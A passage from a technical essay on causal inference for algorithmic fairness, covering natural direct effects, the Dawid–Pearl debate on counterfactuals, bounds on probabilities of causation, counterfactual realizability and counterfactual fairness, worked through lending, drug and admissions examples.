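| Man (A=0) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Woman (A=1) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

As before, P(M=1 | do(A=0)) = 0.2 and P(M=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.8. Y_{a,m} is the decision a person would get with sex a and job m, and M_a is the job that person would have with sex a.

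The controlled direct effect is the effect of sex when an intervention gives everybody the same job:

CDE(m) = E[Y_{1,m}] − E[Y_{0,m}]

It is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 if everybody works full-time and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if everybody works part-time. The total effect lets the job respond to sex:

TE = E[Y_1] − E[Y_0]

The refusal rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78 with A=1 and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34 with A=0, so the total effect is 0.44. Both effects are interventional because each compares averages from separate altered worlds.

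The natural direct effect changes a person's sex but leaves them in the job they would have had as a man:

NDE = E[Y_{1,M_0}] − E[Y_0]

Here 80% are in full-time work and 20% in part-time work, as men are, and the officers treat them all as women. The refusal rate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, and the effect is 0.42 − 0.34 = 0.08. The total indirect effect accounts for the rest. It keeps sex at 1 and changes the job from the one the person would have had as a man to the one they would have had as a woman:

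TIE = E[Y_1] − E[Y_{1,M_0}] = 0.78 − 0.42 = 0.36

Pearl (2001) introduced definitions of this kind to give direct and indirect effects a meaning without fixing any variable at a single value. A controlled direct effect requires fixing one. In the example, the direct effect is 0 among full-time workers and 0.4 among part-time workers, and a lender who knows only one of these figures learns little about how much the direct effect matters in practice. The natural direct effect is the average of the two, weighted by the shares of men in full-time and part-time work.

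One could also weight by women's jobs, which gives a direct effect of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and leaves 0.12 for the indirect effect. The two splits differ because sex and part-time work interact, with part-time work raising the refusal rate by 0.2 for men and by 0.6 for women. An analyst could correctly report that either 82% (0.36/0.44) or 27% (0.12/0.44) of the total effect passes through the job. Some debiasing methods subtract one of these effects from a network's output, so their results depend on which effect they subtract.

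### What the natural effects assume

The quantity Y_{1,M_0} takes the decision from a world in which the person is a woman and the job from a world in which the same person is a man. Correa and colleagues proved a theorem that rewrites any such nested expression without the nesting. Applied here, it gives

P(Y_{1,M_0}=1) = Σ_m P(Y_{1,m}=1, M_0=m)

Each term is the probability that one person has a certain decision in one world and a certain job in the other, so the natural effects belong to the third rung. The calculation of 0.42 replaced each of these joint probabilities with a product, as in the mediation formula that Wang and colleagues give:

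E[Y_{1,M_0}] = Σ_m E[Y | A=1, M=m] P(M=m | A=0)

This requires two kinds of assumption. The no-confounding assumptions are that sex shares no unmeasured common cause with the job or with the decision, and that the job shares none with the decision among people of the same sex. They let the analyst use rates from records in place of rates under intervention, and an experiment that sets both sex and job could in principle check them. The cross-world assumption is that M_0 is independent of Y_{1,m}, which means that knowing the job a person would have had as a man doesn't help predict how officers would treat that person as a woman in a given job.

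The cross-world assumption can fail while all the others hold. Suppose that men work part-time only because of poor health and women only because of childcare, which is unrelated to health. Suppose also that the officers ignore health in men's applications but refuse every woman in poor health. Within each sex, job and decision then have no common cause. But M_0=1 now means poor health, which affects how the officers treat women. All the refusal rates above stay the same if officers refuse healthy women 12.5% of the time when they work full-time and 87.5% when they work part-time. The rate for Y_{1,M_0} is then 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.30, and the natural direct effect is −0.04 instead of 0.08. No experiment that sets sex and job and records the decision could distinguish this case from one where the assumption holds. Under other patterns of dependence that also fit every such experiment,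 the effect can be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.16. In this case, an analyst with health records could detect the problem and calculate the effect separately for healthy and unhealthy people.

Structural causal models often include the cross-world assumption without stating it, because it follows if the background factors of different equations are independent. Wang and colleagues count the constraints this independence adds in a model with a binary covariate, treatment and outcome. The joint distribution of all the potential outcomes has 127 free dimensions. Assuming no unmeasured confounding of treatment and outcome reduces these to 123, while assuming independent background factors reduces them to 19. None of the 104 additional constraints is needed to estimate the average treatment effect, and most concern outcomes in different worlds.

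An auditor can sometimes avoid the cross-world assumption by changing the attribute for the decision-maker alone. If the auditor puts a woman's name on applications from men, the officers see a woman with the job and health record that the applicant has as a man. The resulting refusal rate is the mean of Y_{1,M_0}, which would be 0.30 in the health example. For the lender's network, changing the sex field on every man's record and averaging the change in score gives the natural direct effect of 0.08, and doing the same with women's records gives 0.32. So a test that edits the input, averaged over real records, measures the direct effect of the attribute as the form presents it, but it does not measure the effect that passes through the job.

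### Dawid's objection and the replies

The statistician Philip Dawid doubts that causal inference should use counterfactual quantities at all. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he objected that nobody can observe a counterfactual or check the modelling assumptions made about it, even though the conclusions may be sensitive to those assumptions. He also considers counterfactuals unnecessary for most purposes. *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is* (Dawid, 2020) explains why, using the example of someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take an aspirin. This person needs a probability distribution for how long the headache will last under each choice, and a measure of how bad each duration would be. They don't need to know how their own duration with aspirin is related to their duration without it. A randomized trial supplies both probability distributions,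 since someone who takes the aspirin becomes comparable to the treated group and someone who doesn't becomes comparable to the control group.

This objection does not apply to the average difference E[Y_1 − Y_0], because it equals the difference between two averages. Dawid contrasts it with the average of the individual ratios Y_1/Y_0, which does depend on the coupling. Suppose that with or without aspirin, half of all headaches last one hour and half last two. If aspirin has no effect on anyone, the average ratio is 1. If it doubles the length of the short headaches and halves the length of the long ones, the average ratio is 1.25, though a trial would give the same results in both cases.

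Some quantities that look counterfactual can also be calculated from ordinary averages. Dawid derives one of them, the effect of a treatment on those who receive it, E[Y_1 − Y_0 | X=1], much as in the example of the AI physician. For the invented hypertension drug, this effect is survival under current practice minus survival without the drug, divided by the share of patients who take it: (0.442 − 0.40)/0.29, or about 0.14. Similarly, a lender choosing between two scoring models can compare the refusals and defaults expected under each without asking what would have happened to any particular past applicant.

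Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that counterfactuals have as much empirical content as Ohm's law. The law gives the voltage across a resistor for currents other than the one now flowing. Nobody can pass two different currents through the resistor at once, yet physicists test the law all the time. Pearl writes Dawid's two questions about aspirin in symbols, with X=1 for taking it and Y=1 for still having a headache half an hour later. "Will aspirin help?" becomes P(Y_1=0) − P(Y_0=0), and "Was it the aspirin that helped?" becomes P(Y_0=1 | X=1, Y=0). Pearl thinks an experimenter can test even the question about the past, by following the same people through a series of headaches and checking whether those who once recovered after an aspirin are more likely than average to benefit from the next one. Pearl adds that if a conclusion has no practical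 consequences, basing it on a wrong assumption does no harm, and if it has some, they provide a test of the assumption.

Like any retesting, this requires stable responses. Pearl believes that an experimenter can check whether responses are stable, but Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, think it is usually more appropriate to let potential outcomes vary from one occasion to the next. Repetition is also impossible when the outcome is death. The dilemma is weaker than it seems, because a conclusion can have consequences that never reveal whether it was right. If a court awards damages to a rejected applicant, the applicant receives the money, but nothing afterwards shows whether the applicant would have got the job as a man.

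Pearl also has an argument for counterfactuals that doesn't depend on testing. He concedes that many problems about the effects of actions can be solved without them, but points out that the main results of the preceding two decades were found with them. He likens Dawid's rule to banning division in order to avoid dividing by zero. This is a good reason to use potential outcomes as a working tool, but not to trust a final answer that changes with the coupling, and Pearl insists that the questions put to a model be empirically testable. He later described Dawid's framework, in *Causation and decision* (2022), as compatible in many respects with causal graphs.

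Researchers still disagree about whether medical decisions should depend on counterfactuals. Pearl and colleagues have proposed choosing treatments by their probabilities of saving or harming individual patients, which depend on both potential outcomes. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that when the outcome is death, choosing a policy this way will generally lead to more deaths than comparing survival rates. Suppose a treatment saves ten patients in a hundred and kills five who would have lived. Five more patients survive with the treatment than without it, but a rule that counts a death caused by treatment as three times as bad as a death that treatment could have prevented would reject it.

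Scott Mueller and Pearl answered with an example in which only a counterfactual analysis appeared to detect a harmful treatment. According to *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), the comparison was uneven because only the counterfactual analysis used the non-experimental data. The paper proves that under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree about harm once both use the same information. Dawid's side therefore has the stronger case when the goal is to choose future actions. A debiasing project that just has to decide which model to deploy usually needs only interventional quantities, the second rung of the causal ladder.

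### Where Dawid accepts counterfactuals

Dawid makes an exception for questions about the causes of something that has already happened. Dawid and Musio discuss a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that the drug can cause diabetes and also that it had done so in their own cases. The court found that the evidence did not establish that daily doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams can cause diabetes, left the possibility open for 80 milligrams, and rejected the individual claims in the two test cases.

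Dawid and Musio use the example of a woman called Juanita to show why the individual claim raises a different kind of question. If Juanita is deciding whether to take the drug, her future health is unknown, and data on similar people can give the probability of each outcome under each choice. If she took 80 milligrams a day for three years and developed diabetes, both facts are known, but the relation between them is still uncertain. Courts often ask whether she would have developed diabetes but for the drug, and this "but for" test can't be stated without a counterfactual. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid says it annoys him that he hasn't been able to escape counterfactuals.

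Even someone who accepts counterfactuals has to make them precise by deciding whether the alternative to Juanita's treatment is no drug, 40 milligrams, or two years instead of three, and which facts stay the same in the imagined world. Dawid and Musio call the choice of what to keep the same "a matter of imagination rather than science", to be made for the problem at hand. They cite lawsuits in which American states sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, arguing that the companies had concealed the dangers. Had the companies published what they knew, more people would have given up smoking and lived longer, which might have cost the health services more. The states' claim makes sense only if people in the imagined world live exactly as long as they really did but in better health, even though the companies' conduct affected how long people lived.

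The claim that a lender refused a woman because of her sex requires the same kind of decision, in this case about which man to compare her with. For the part-time applicant, a man with her job has a refusal rate of 0.5, while a man with the job she would have had as a man may have a rate of 0.3. Data can inform these rates, but the choice of comparison depends on what the complaint is about, and whoever builds the debiasing method has to make that choice before estimating anything.

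## What experiments can and cannot settle about a counterfactual

If a debiasing goal requires a counterfactual quantity, the next step is to find out whether that quantity is identified. Ordinary data determine some counterfactual quantities. For many others, the data give only a range, and getting a single value requires a further assumption about individuals.

### A counterfactual that follows from records and a trial

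An analyst has hospital records and a randomized trial of the invented hypertension drug, and wants to know how many of the patients who went without the drug would have survived with it. This is P(Y_1=1 | X=0), and the subtraction from the example of the AI physician gives the answer. The records show how much the patients who took the drug contribute to the survival rate in the trial's treated arm, and the rest comes from those who went without it:

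P(Y_1=1 | X=0) = [P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(X=1, Y=1)] / P(X=0) = (0.25 − 0.215)/0.71 = 0.049

The formula requires no causal graph, but the trial and the records must describe the same population.

It also requires that X have only two values. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a casino with three slot machines. Each machine pays out 40% of the time, both to customers who choose it and to customers sent there at random. A data scientist suspects that the casino predicts each customer's choice, then sets that machine to pay out 40% of the time and the other two 60% and 20%. In the data scientist's model, customers who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0, and customers who chose machine 1 would have won there only 20% of the time. If the casino predicts nothing, both figures are 40%. Records of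 customers' choices and a randomized trial are consistent with both possibilities, because they determine only the average of the two figures. They can leave the same ambiguity when a protected attribute has three or more values, as ethnicity usually does.

A causal graph can settle a counterfactual that experiments alone cannot. If X and Y share no background factors in the graph, then the customers' choices carry no information about how they would do on any machine, and all the figures are 40%. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) characterizes the counterfactual probabilities that follow from a graph and the results of every possible experiment. Correa and colleagues give an algorithm for the more common case in which only some experiments are available. The algorithm is complete, so if it finds no formula, the quantity is not identified from that graph and those data.

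### Bounds when the outcome is part of the evidence

Questions about an individual decision usually condition on its outcome. For patients who went without the drug and died, the relevant probability is P(Y_1=1 | X=0, Y=0). The subtraction above shows that 3.5% of all patients went without the drug and would have survived with it, but not how many of them died. Since 22.7% of patients went without the drug and survived, all of the 3.5% may have survived, in which case the drug would have saved none of those who died. If all of the 3.5% died, they would make up 0.035/0.483, or 7.2%, of the patients who went without the drug and died. The probability therefore lies between 0 and 0.072, and its true value in the model is 0.022.

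Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive such bounds for three quantities. With X=1 for the treatment and Y=1 for the outcome it may have caused, they are:

- the probability of necessity, P(Y_0=0 | X=1, Y=1), that a treated case with the outcome would not have had it without the treatment
- the probability of sufficiency, P(Y_1=1 | X=0, Y=0), that an untreated case without the outcome would have had it with the treatment
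- the probability of necessity and sufficiency, P(Y_1=1, Y_0=0), that a case drawn from the whole population has the outcome with the treatment and not without it

They use linear programming. The unknowns are eight shares, which come from sorting the population by both potential outcomes and by whether each case received the treatment. The records and the trial fix certain sums of these shares, and the program finds the largest and smallest value of the quantity that those sums allow. The resulting bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or more assumptions. For the probability of necessity and sufficiency, the lower bound is the largest of

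0, P(Y_1=1) − P(Y_0=1), P(Y=1) − P(Y_0=1), P(Y_1=1) − P(Y=1)

and the upper bound is the smallest of

P(Y_1=1), P(Y_0=0), P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, Y=0), P(Y_1=1) − P(Y_0=1) + P(X=1, Y=0) + P(X=0, Y=1)

For the hypertension drug, the bounds depend on the available data as follows.

| Quantity | Trial only | Records only | Both | Both, with hypertension recorded | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
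| Necessity | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.195 to 0.544 | 0.298 to 0.304 | 0.300 |
| Sufficiency | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.072 | 0.015 to 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.698 | 0.042 to 0.152 | 0.071 to 0.084 | 0.075 |

The trial alone is compatible with a drug that saves nobody. Together with the records, it shows that the drug would save at least 4.2% of patients. Since the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points on average, it would also kill at least 19.2%.

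Recording a relevant characteristic can narrow the bounds greatly. As in the adjustment formula, taking the drug is as good as random among patients with the same hypertension status. All patients with hypertension who take the drug survive, so the 0.7% of patients who had hypertension, went without the drug and died would all have lived with it. Among patients without hypertension, only 1.6% survive on the drug, so they add at most another 1.1% of the population. Dividing the lower and upper totals, 0.0071 and 0.0184, by 0.483 gives bounds of 0.015 and 0.038.

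Wide bounds can still be enough to answer the question. In the lending example, loan officers refuse 78% of women and would refuse 34% of the same people if they were men. The probability that a refused woman would have got the loan as a man is therefore at least (0.78 − 0.34)/0.78, or 0.56, and at most 0.66/0.78, or 0.85. If the standard is "more probable than not", the lower bound meets it. Tian and Pearl write that courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubles the risk. Without confounding, a risk that more than doubles guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. The rule is conservative because the probability may exceed one half even when the risk less than doubles.

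### Assumptions that reduce the range to a single value

Monotonicity is the assumption that a treatment changes outcomes in only one direction. For a drug, this means that the drug kills nobody who would have lived without it. The share of patients saved then equals the average effect, and the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency both equal their lower bounds. In the lending example, monotonicity means that no woman gets a loan that the officers would have refused her as a man. The refused woman's probability is then exactly 0.56, but the assumption is false if even a few officers favour women.

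Data can refute monotonicity, which here is the assumption that the hypertension drug kills nobody. Under current practice, 44% of patients survive. If everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, so it must kill some patients. If no one took it, 40% would survive, so it must also save some. Tian and Pearl recommend this comparison with current practice as a simple test.

Passing the test does not confirm the assumption. The data from the two-coin trial pass, but they also fit Model 2, in which the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) compares six pieces of information that an analyst might use to narrow a range. Five are results of feasible trials. The sixth is the share of cases that the treatment harms, which the paper labels an assumption because no trial can measure it.

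For outcomes on a scale, such as a credit score, a common assumption is additive noise:

Y = m(X) + U

Under this equation, a change in X shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount. A trial can refute it by showing a different spread of outcomes in each arm, as in van Amsterdam's simulation, but equal spreads don't prove it. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* gives an example in which health scores have a standard deviation of 1 at every dose of a drug and an average of m(t) at dose t, which is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. A patient scored 5 at dose 4, 2.8 below average, and the analyst wants to know what the patient would have scored at dose 6.

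With additive noise, the patient would again have been 2.8 below average, at 6.9. A second model subtracts the noise at doses above 5 instead of adding it, so those who do worst at dose 4 do best at dose 6, and the patient would have scored 12.6. In a third model, outcomes at nearby doses are only partly correlated, and the patient would have scored about 8.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Since the noise is symmetric around zero, all three models predict the same distribution of scores at every dose, and no trial that gives each patient one dose can distinguish them.

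A weaker assumption than additive noise is that the outcome depends on a single background factor, Y = f(X, U), and always increases with U. The equation is then invertible, so an analyst can recover U, or at least its rank in the population, from the observed outcome. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) describes the procedure as rank transport, in which the analyst finds the quantile of the observed outcome under the actual treatment and takes the outcome at the same quantile under the other treatment. Van Amsterdam's corrected model does this. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) proves identification results for equations that are invertible in their background factors, and these results allow for some unobserved confounding. Invertibility alone is too weak, since the second dose model is also invertible at each dose. The outcome must also move in the same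 direction with U under every treatment.

This means that people would keep the same rank order under either treatment. If one woman's credit score is higher than another's, it would also have been higher had both been men. A trial shows each person under only one treatment, so it cannot reveal whether two people would have switched order. When the outcome is yes or no, such as survival, the same idea reduces to monotonicity. Everyone ranked above some threshold survives, and the treatment moves the threshold up or down.

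An image or a text has many dimensions, so there is no single ranking to preserve. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) describes the possible matchings as transport maps, which pair each outcome in one distribution with an outcome in another. Many maps connect the same two distributions. The paper concludes that counterfactual statements rest on the analyst's convictions.

Physical knowledge can sometimes justify an assumption that would otherwise rest on conviction. *Counterfactual World Models* studies networks that predict how a physical scene will develop after an action. It shows that if actions and disturbances affect the scene through separate channels, additive noise holds approximately, and it derives a limit on the error. An engineer may have good reason to believe that the channels are separate for a robot arm, but a lender has no comparable knowledge of how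 being a man would have changed an applicant's career.

### Why a perfect fit does not settle the coupling

A more flexible model still needs such assumptions. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, study neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose equations are neural networks and whose background factors are random numbers between 0 and 1. They prove that for any structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables, some neural causal model agrees with it on all three rungs. But the causal hierarchy theorem applies here too, because a class of networks this flexible also contains models that fit the data equally well and disagree on higher rungs. Training only for fit to the data therefore can't single out the right model, even with more data of the same kind.

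Xia and colleagues (2022) turn this problem into a test for identification. They build the causal graph into the network and search for two versions that fit the data equally well, one with the highest possible value of the counterfactual probability and one with the lowest. If the values match, the quantity is identified and the shared value is the estimate. Otherwise, the graph and the data do not determine it. For Joe in the two-coin trial, the two values would be 1 and 0, a disagreement that training a single network would not reveal.

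*Canonical Representations* proposes keeping the testable and untestable parts of a model separate. The analyst first estimates the distribution of outcomes under each intervention, which experiments can check. The analyst then chooses a coupling, which specifies how outcomes in different worlds go together, because there is no data to estimate it from. Ordinary structural equations mix the two parts. In the dose example, doubling m(t) would change the results of every trial but leave each patient's rank the same at all doses. Reversing the ranks would require changing how the noise enters the equation. Separating the parts lets an analyst try several couplings and see whether the conclusion about a person changes. The method assumes that the causal graph is known and that the background factors of different equations are independent.

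### Counterfactuals that an experiment can sample

A better experiment can measure some third-rung quantities that ordinary trials leave open. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, work out which of them are realizable, meaning that a physical procedure can sample them. Their basic constraint is that a unit can go through each causal mechanism only once. A retested patient counts as a new unit, because the patient may have developed a tolerance to the drug since the first test.

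In an ordinary trial, a coin toss replaces the choice a unit would have made, so that choice goes unrecorded. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe two ways to keep it, which they call counterfactual randomization. One is to record the choice before overriding it. In the casino, an experimenter could ask customers which machine they want and then send them to a random one. The win rate on machine 0 among those who wanted machine 2 would show whether the casino predicts choices, provided asking doesn't change what the customers or the casino do.

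The other way is to change what a decision-maker perceives and leave the person unchanged, as in the earlier example of putting women's names on men's applications. In Raghavan and Bareinboim's version, an AI system issues speeding tickets from camera footage, and auditors suspect that it penalizes certain car colours. Colour may also affect speed, because other drivers react to a red car. The auditors take footage of blue cars, recolour the cars red and run the system again. The speed in the footage is still the speed of a blue car, so the resulting ticket rate is the mean of Y_{red, Z_blue}, the nested term in the natural direct effect, where Z is speed. The method works even if something unrecorded, such as an obstacle on the road, affects both speed and the system's decision.

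The method has several conditions:

- The experimenter can edit something that carries all the information about the attribute that reaches the decision-maker, such as the pixels that show a car's colour. If a CV also reveals an applicant's race through a club membership, changing the name is not enough.
- The edit affects only the intended decision and leaves the person's other characteristics as they were.
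- No mechanism has to run twice for the same unit with different inputs. With every possible edit available, a distribution is realizable if and only if tracing its terms back through the causal graph never requires two versions of the same variable.

Deriving the natural direct effect for the whole population from the ticket rate for recoloured cars also requires that colour share no unmeasured cause with speed or with the decision.

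The third condition permits some combinations that look impossible. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college with two models that receive the same CV, one for admission and one for financial aid. The college wants to know whether applicants who pass the first model and fail the second would still fail the second if it were given a name associated with another race. The models may share biases from past decisions, so testing each one separately doesn't give the answer. But the college can send each model a copy of the CV with a different name. It couldn't run this test if one human reader first summarized each CV for both models, because that reader would have to read the same CV for the first time under two names. In simulations, nearly half of the classifiers trained to satisfy interventional fairness measures still showed a disparity of more than 5 percentage points on the counterfactual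 measure, whereas those trained on the counterfactual measure nearly always met the requirement.

P(Y_1=1 | X=0, Y=0) violates the third condition, as does the joint distribution of Y_1 and Y_0, because measuring it requires running the mechanism that produces the outcome twice on the same case. This is possible with a deterministic network but not with a human loan officer.

Yang and Bareinboim's *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* sorts assumptions, as well as quantities, by realizability. It defines causal graphs whose assumptions concern only distributions that somebody could sample in principle. In the casino, "the customers' choices carry no information about how they would do on machine 0" is such an assumption, because the experiment with stated choices could refute it. These graphs exclude assumptions about the joint distribution of Y_1 and Y_0, which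 nobody could sample. Sampling a distribution in practice also depends on whether the necessary actions are available, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* requires the analyst to list them.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* that if a counterfactual quantity is not realizable even in principle, no causal graph identifies it from any combination of records, trials and counterfactual randomization, unless the analyst adds assumptions about the form of the equations. Data from counterfactual randomization can still narrow the bounds on such a quantity. In a simulated version of the speeding cameras with three car colours, ordinary trials left a range for the nested term in the natural direct effect, and recoloured footage reduced it to the true value of 0.686. The recoloured footage also narrowed the range for the probability that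 a driver with one outcome would have had a different one in a car of another colour (in truth 0.395), but did not reduce it to a single value.

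## Counterfactual fairness in decisions about people

Counterfactual fairness is the best-known attempt to turn a third-rung quantity into a requirement on prediction models. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every person with protected attribute A=a and other recorded characteristics X=x, every possible prediction y and every other value a' of the attribute,

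P(Ŷ_a = y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ_a' = y | X=x, A=a)

Ŷ_a is the prediction the person actually gets, and Ŷ_a' is the one they would have got had A been a'. Changing A may also change everything it influences, including the predictor's inputs. For the lender, a woman's risk score should equal the score she would have had as a man, in whatever job she would then have held.

Kusner and colleagues also considered the interventional requirement that P(Ŷ=1 | do(A=a)) be the same for every a. They rejected it because it constrains only an average, so a process could strongly favour half of the people and strongly disfavour the other half, as in the hiring example with two recruiters. Their own formula doesn't always exclude this either, because it compares distributions. If the file records an applicant's sex but not which recruiter read it, the chance of making the shortlist is 1/2 on both sides of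 the equation, even though every decision would have been different had the applicant been of the other sex.

A stricter version, P(Ŷ_a = Ŷ_a' | X=x, A=a) = 1, does exclude it. Kusner and colleagues mention this version but prefer the looser one, and the two versions agree for the predictors their procedure builds. Silva, one of the paper's authors, thinks the versions differ only in useless cases. That view is reasonable for someone designing a predictor, but an auditor may well encounter a process like the one with two recruiters.

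Conditioning the interventional expression on X doesn't make it a correct criterion for counterfactual fairness. In the example of the biased test, which gives group 1 ten extra points, a predictor that subtracts those points is counterfactually fair. But among people who score 60, it predicts 60 if everybody has A=0 and 50 if everybody has A=1, because different people score 60 in each case.

### Building a counterfactually fair predictor

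A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not affect, either directly or through other variables. Few recorded facts about a person are of this kind, so Kusner and colleagues reconstruct the background factors and use those instead:

1. Posit a causal model in which A and the background factors U produce the recorded characteristics.
2. For each person in the training data, infer U from x and a. If the evidence leaves U uncertain, draw several values from P(U | x, a).
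3. Train a predictor of the outcome on the inferred U and on any recorded variables that A does not affect.
4. For a new person, infer U in the same way and average the resulting predictions.

The predictor usually has to use the protected attribute to remove its influence. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges them, even though it doesn't use race. In a linear version, the preference for red is X = αA + βU and the accident rate is Y = γU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. A regression of accidents on both colour and race gives (γ/β)(X − αA), which equals γU, so an insurer that uses it charges only for aggressiveness.

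This shortcut fails if A affects the outcome by some other route. Suppose a city predicts arrests from where people live, race influences where people live because housing is segregated, and police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others. A regression on neighbourhood and race then retains an effect of race, so the predictor has to use U alone.

Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption:

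- Level 1 uses only recorded variables that A does not affect. The analyst has to know which ones these are but needs no equations.
- Level 2 adds unrecorded causes, such as a student's knowledge, and assumes probability distributions that connect them to the records.
- Level 3 assumes equations that determine the background factors exactly. With additive noise, for example, U is the difference between a person's score and the score expected from A.

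They tried the procedure on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected all the academic results, which ruled out Level 1. At Level 2, they assumed that a single unrecorded factor, knowledge, influenced the earlier grades, the exam and the first-year grades. At Level 3, they regressed the earlier grades and exam scores on race and sex and used the residuals, the parts the regression leaves unexplained.

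| Predictor | Inputs | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, earlier grades, exam | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades, exam | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of earlier grades and exam | 0.918 |

The fair predictors had errors 5 to 6% larger than the full model's. Level 3 did better than Level 2 because its stronger assumptions let the predictor use more information from the records. The errors are measured against first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues consider biased too, so some of the lost accuracy may come from not reproducing that bias.

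Kusner and colleagues tested the two ordinary predictors for counterfactual fairness by treating the fitted Level 2 model as true and generating records for the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the unaware one. Changing sex made little difference because sex had only a weak effect on grades and exam scores in the fitted model. They treated the model as true for this test, although they recommend treating structural equations as conjectures.

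A fair prediction also does not change the prejudice that applicants face. Silva discusses a business owner from an ethnic minority whose future customers are prejudiced. The owner is more likely to default than the counterfactually fair score indicates, and may struggle with debt. Silva suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and ranking the remaining applicants by the fair score. Government funds or tax incentives for banks could then cover part of the cost of failures. This is sensible, but the lender then needs both predictions and a policy for combining them, which the definition of counterfactual fairness does not provide.

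### Influences that a decision may keep

The basic definition forbids every influence of A, including influences that many people would accept. In the 1970s, the University of California at Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, largely because women tended to apply to more competitive departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in a model of this case without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. A university with unequal admission rates would therefore violate counterfactual fairness even if every department treated women and men identically.

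Kusner and colleagues propose a path-specific version for such cases. The analyst decides which causal paths from A to the decision are unfair. Variables that are not on any unfair path keep their observed values when A changes to a'. If the analyst treats an applicant's choice of department as free, the analyst keeps it fixed and asks only whether the department would have decided differently. For the lender's part-time applicant, the analyst's decision about which paths are unfair likewise determines whether she keeps her job in the comparison or gets the one she would have had as a man.

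Silva shows how to handle a variable that lies on both kinds of path. Suppose sex affects which course a student takes, and both sex and course affect the student's grade. To accept the effect of sex on course but block its direct effect on grades, a predictor may use the student's actual course and either or both of the grades the student would have had on that course as a woman and as a man. Silva warns that this is easy to define but hard to carry out, since one of those grades is never observed.

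Software can make the choice of paths without anyone noticing. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) measures fairness as the difference between a classifier's predictions for a real record and for a "counterfactual" one, which it generates in two ways. One changes only the protected attribute, which in effect treats every indirect influence of the attribute as acceptable. The other uses a language model to change the features it predicts the attribute would affect. The paper interprets a difference of zero as perfect counterfactual fairness, but that conclusion is only as reliable as the generated records. The second method relies on the language model's predictions instead of an explicit causal model, so an auditor has no equations to inspect.

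### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are equivalent across a population, and support this with a proof in each direction and an experiment on the law-school data. If they are right, the extra work that counterfactual fairness requires is unnecessary.

Their first proof shows that counterfactual fairness implies parity if the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. A fair prediction depends on a person's background factors and not on their group, so if those factors have the same distribution in every group, the predictions do too. Silva accepts that this holds for the basic definition when there is no confounding. The implication doesn't hold for path-specific versions, as the Berkeley case shows, or for a predictor that uses a characteristic correlated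 with the protected attribute but not caused by it. Birthplace, for instance, may be associated with race, so a predictor based on it can be counterfactually fair and still give the groups different average scores.

The proof in the other direction starts with any predictor that satisfies parity, defines its output as the background factor U, and defines a new predictor that returns U. Since U doesn't change when A does, the new predictor is counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter say openly that they construct a causal model they chose themselves. They have therefore shown that every predictor with parity is fair in some causal model, which is different from being fair to actual applicants. Silva calls the mistake reification, which means treating a number computed from the data as if it were a real cause.

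*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an example to show that parity guarantees little. A university can admit equal proportions of women and men by choosing only women who faced few barriers in their education. Even this policy would count as counterfactually fair in the model from Rosenblatt and Witter's proof.

Silva's counterexample uses two potential scores for each person. Suppose test scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 in group 0 and 50 in group 1, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. Group membership shares no causes with the scores. A school subtracts the group mean from each score, divides by 10 and accepts everyone whose result is above 1. About 16% of each group get in, so parity holds. The school accepts an applicant from group 0 who scores 75, which standardizes to 1.5. As a member of group 1, they would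 have needed a score above 60.

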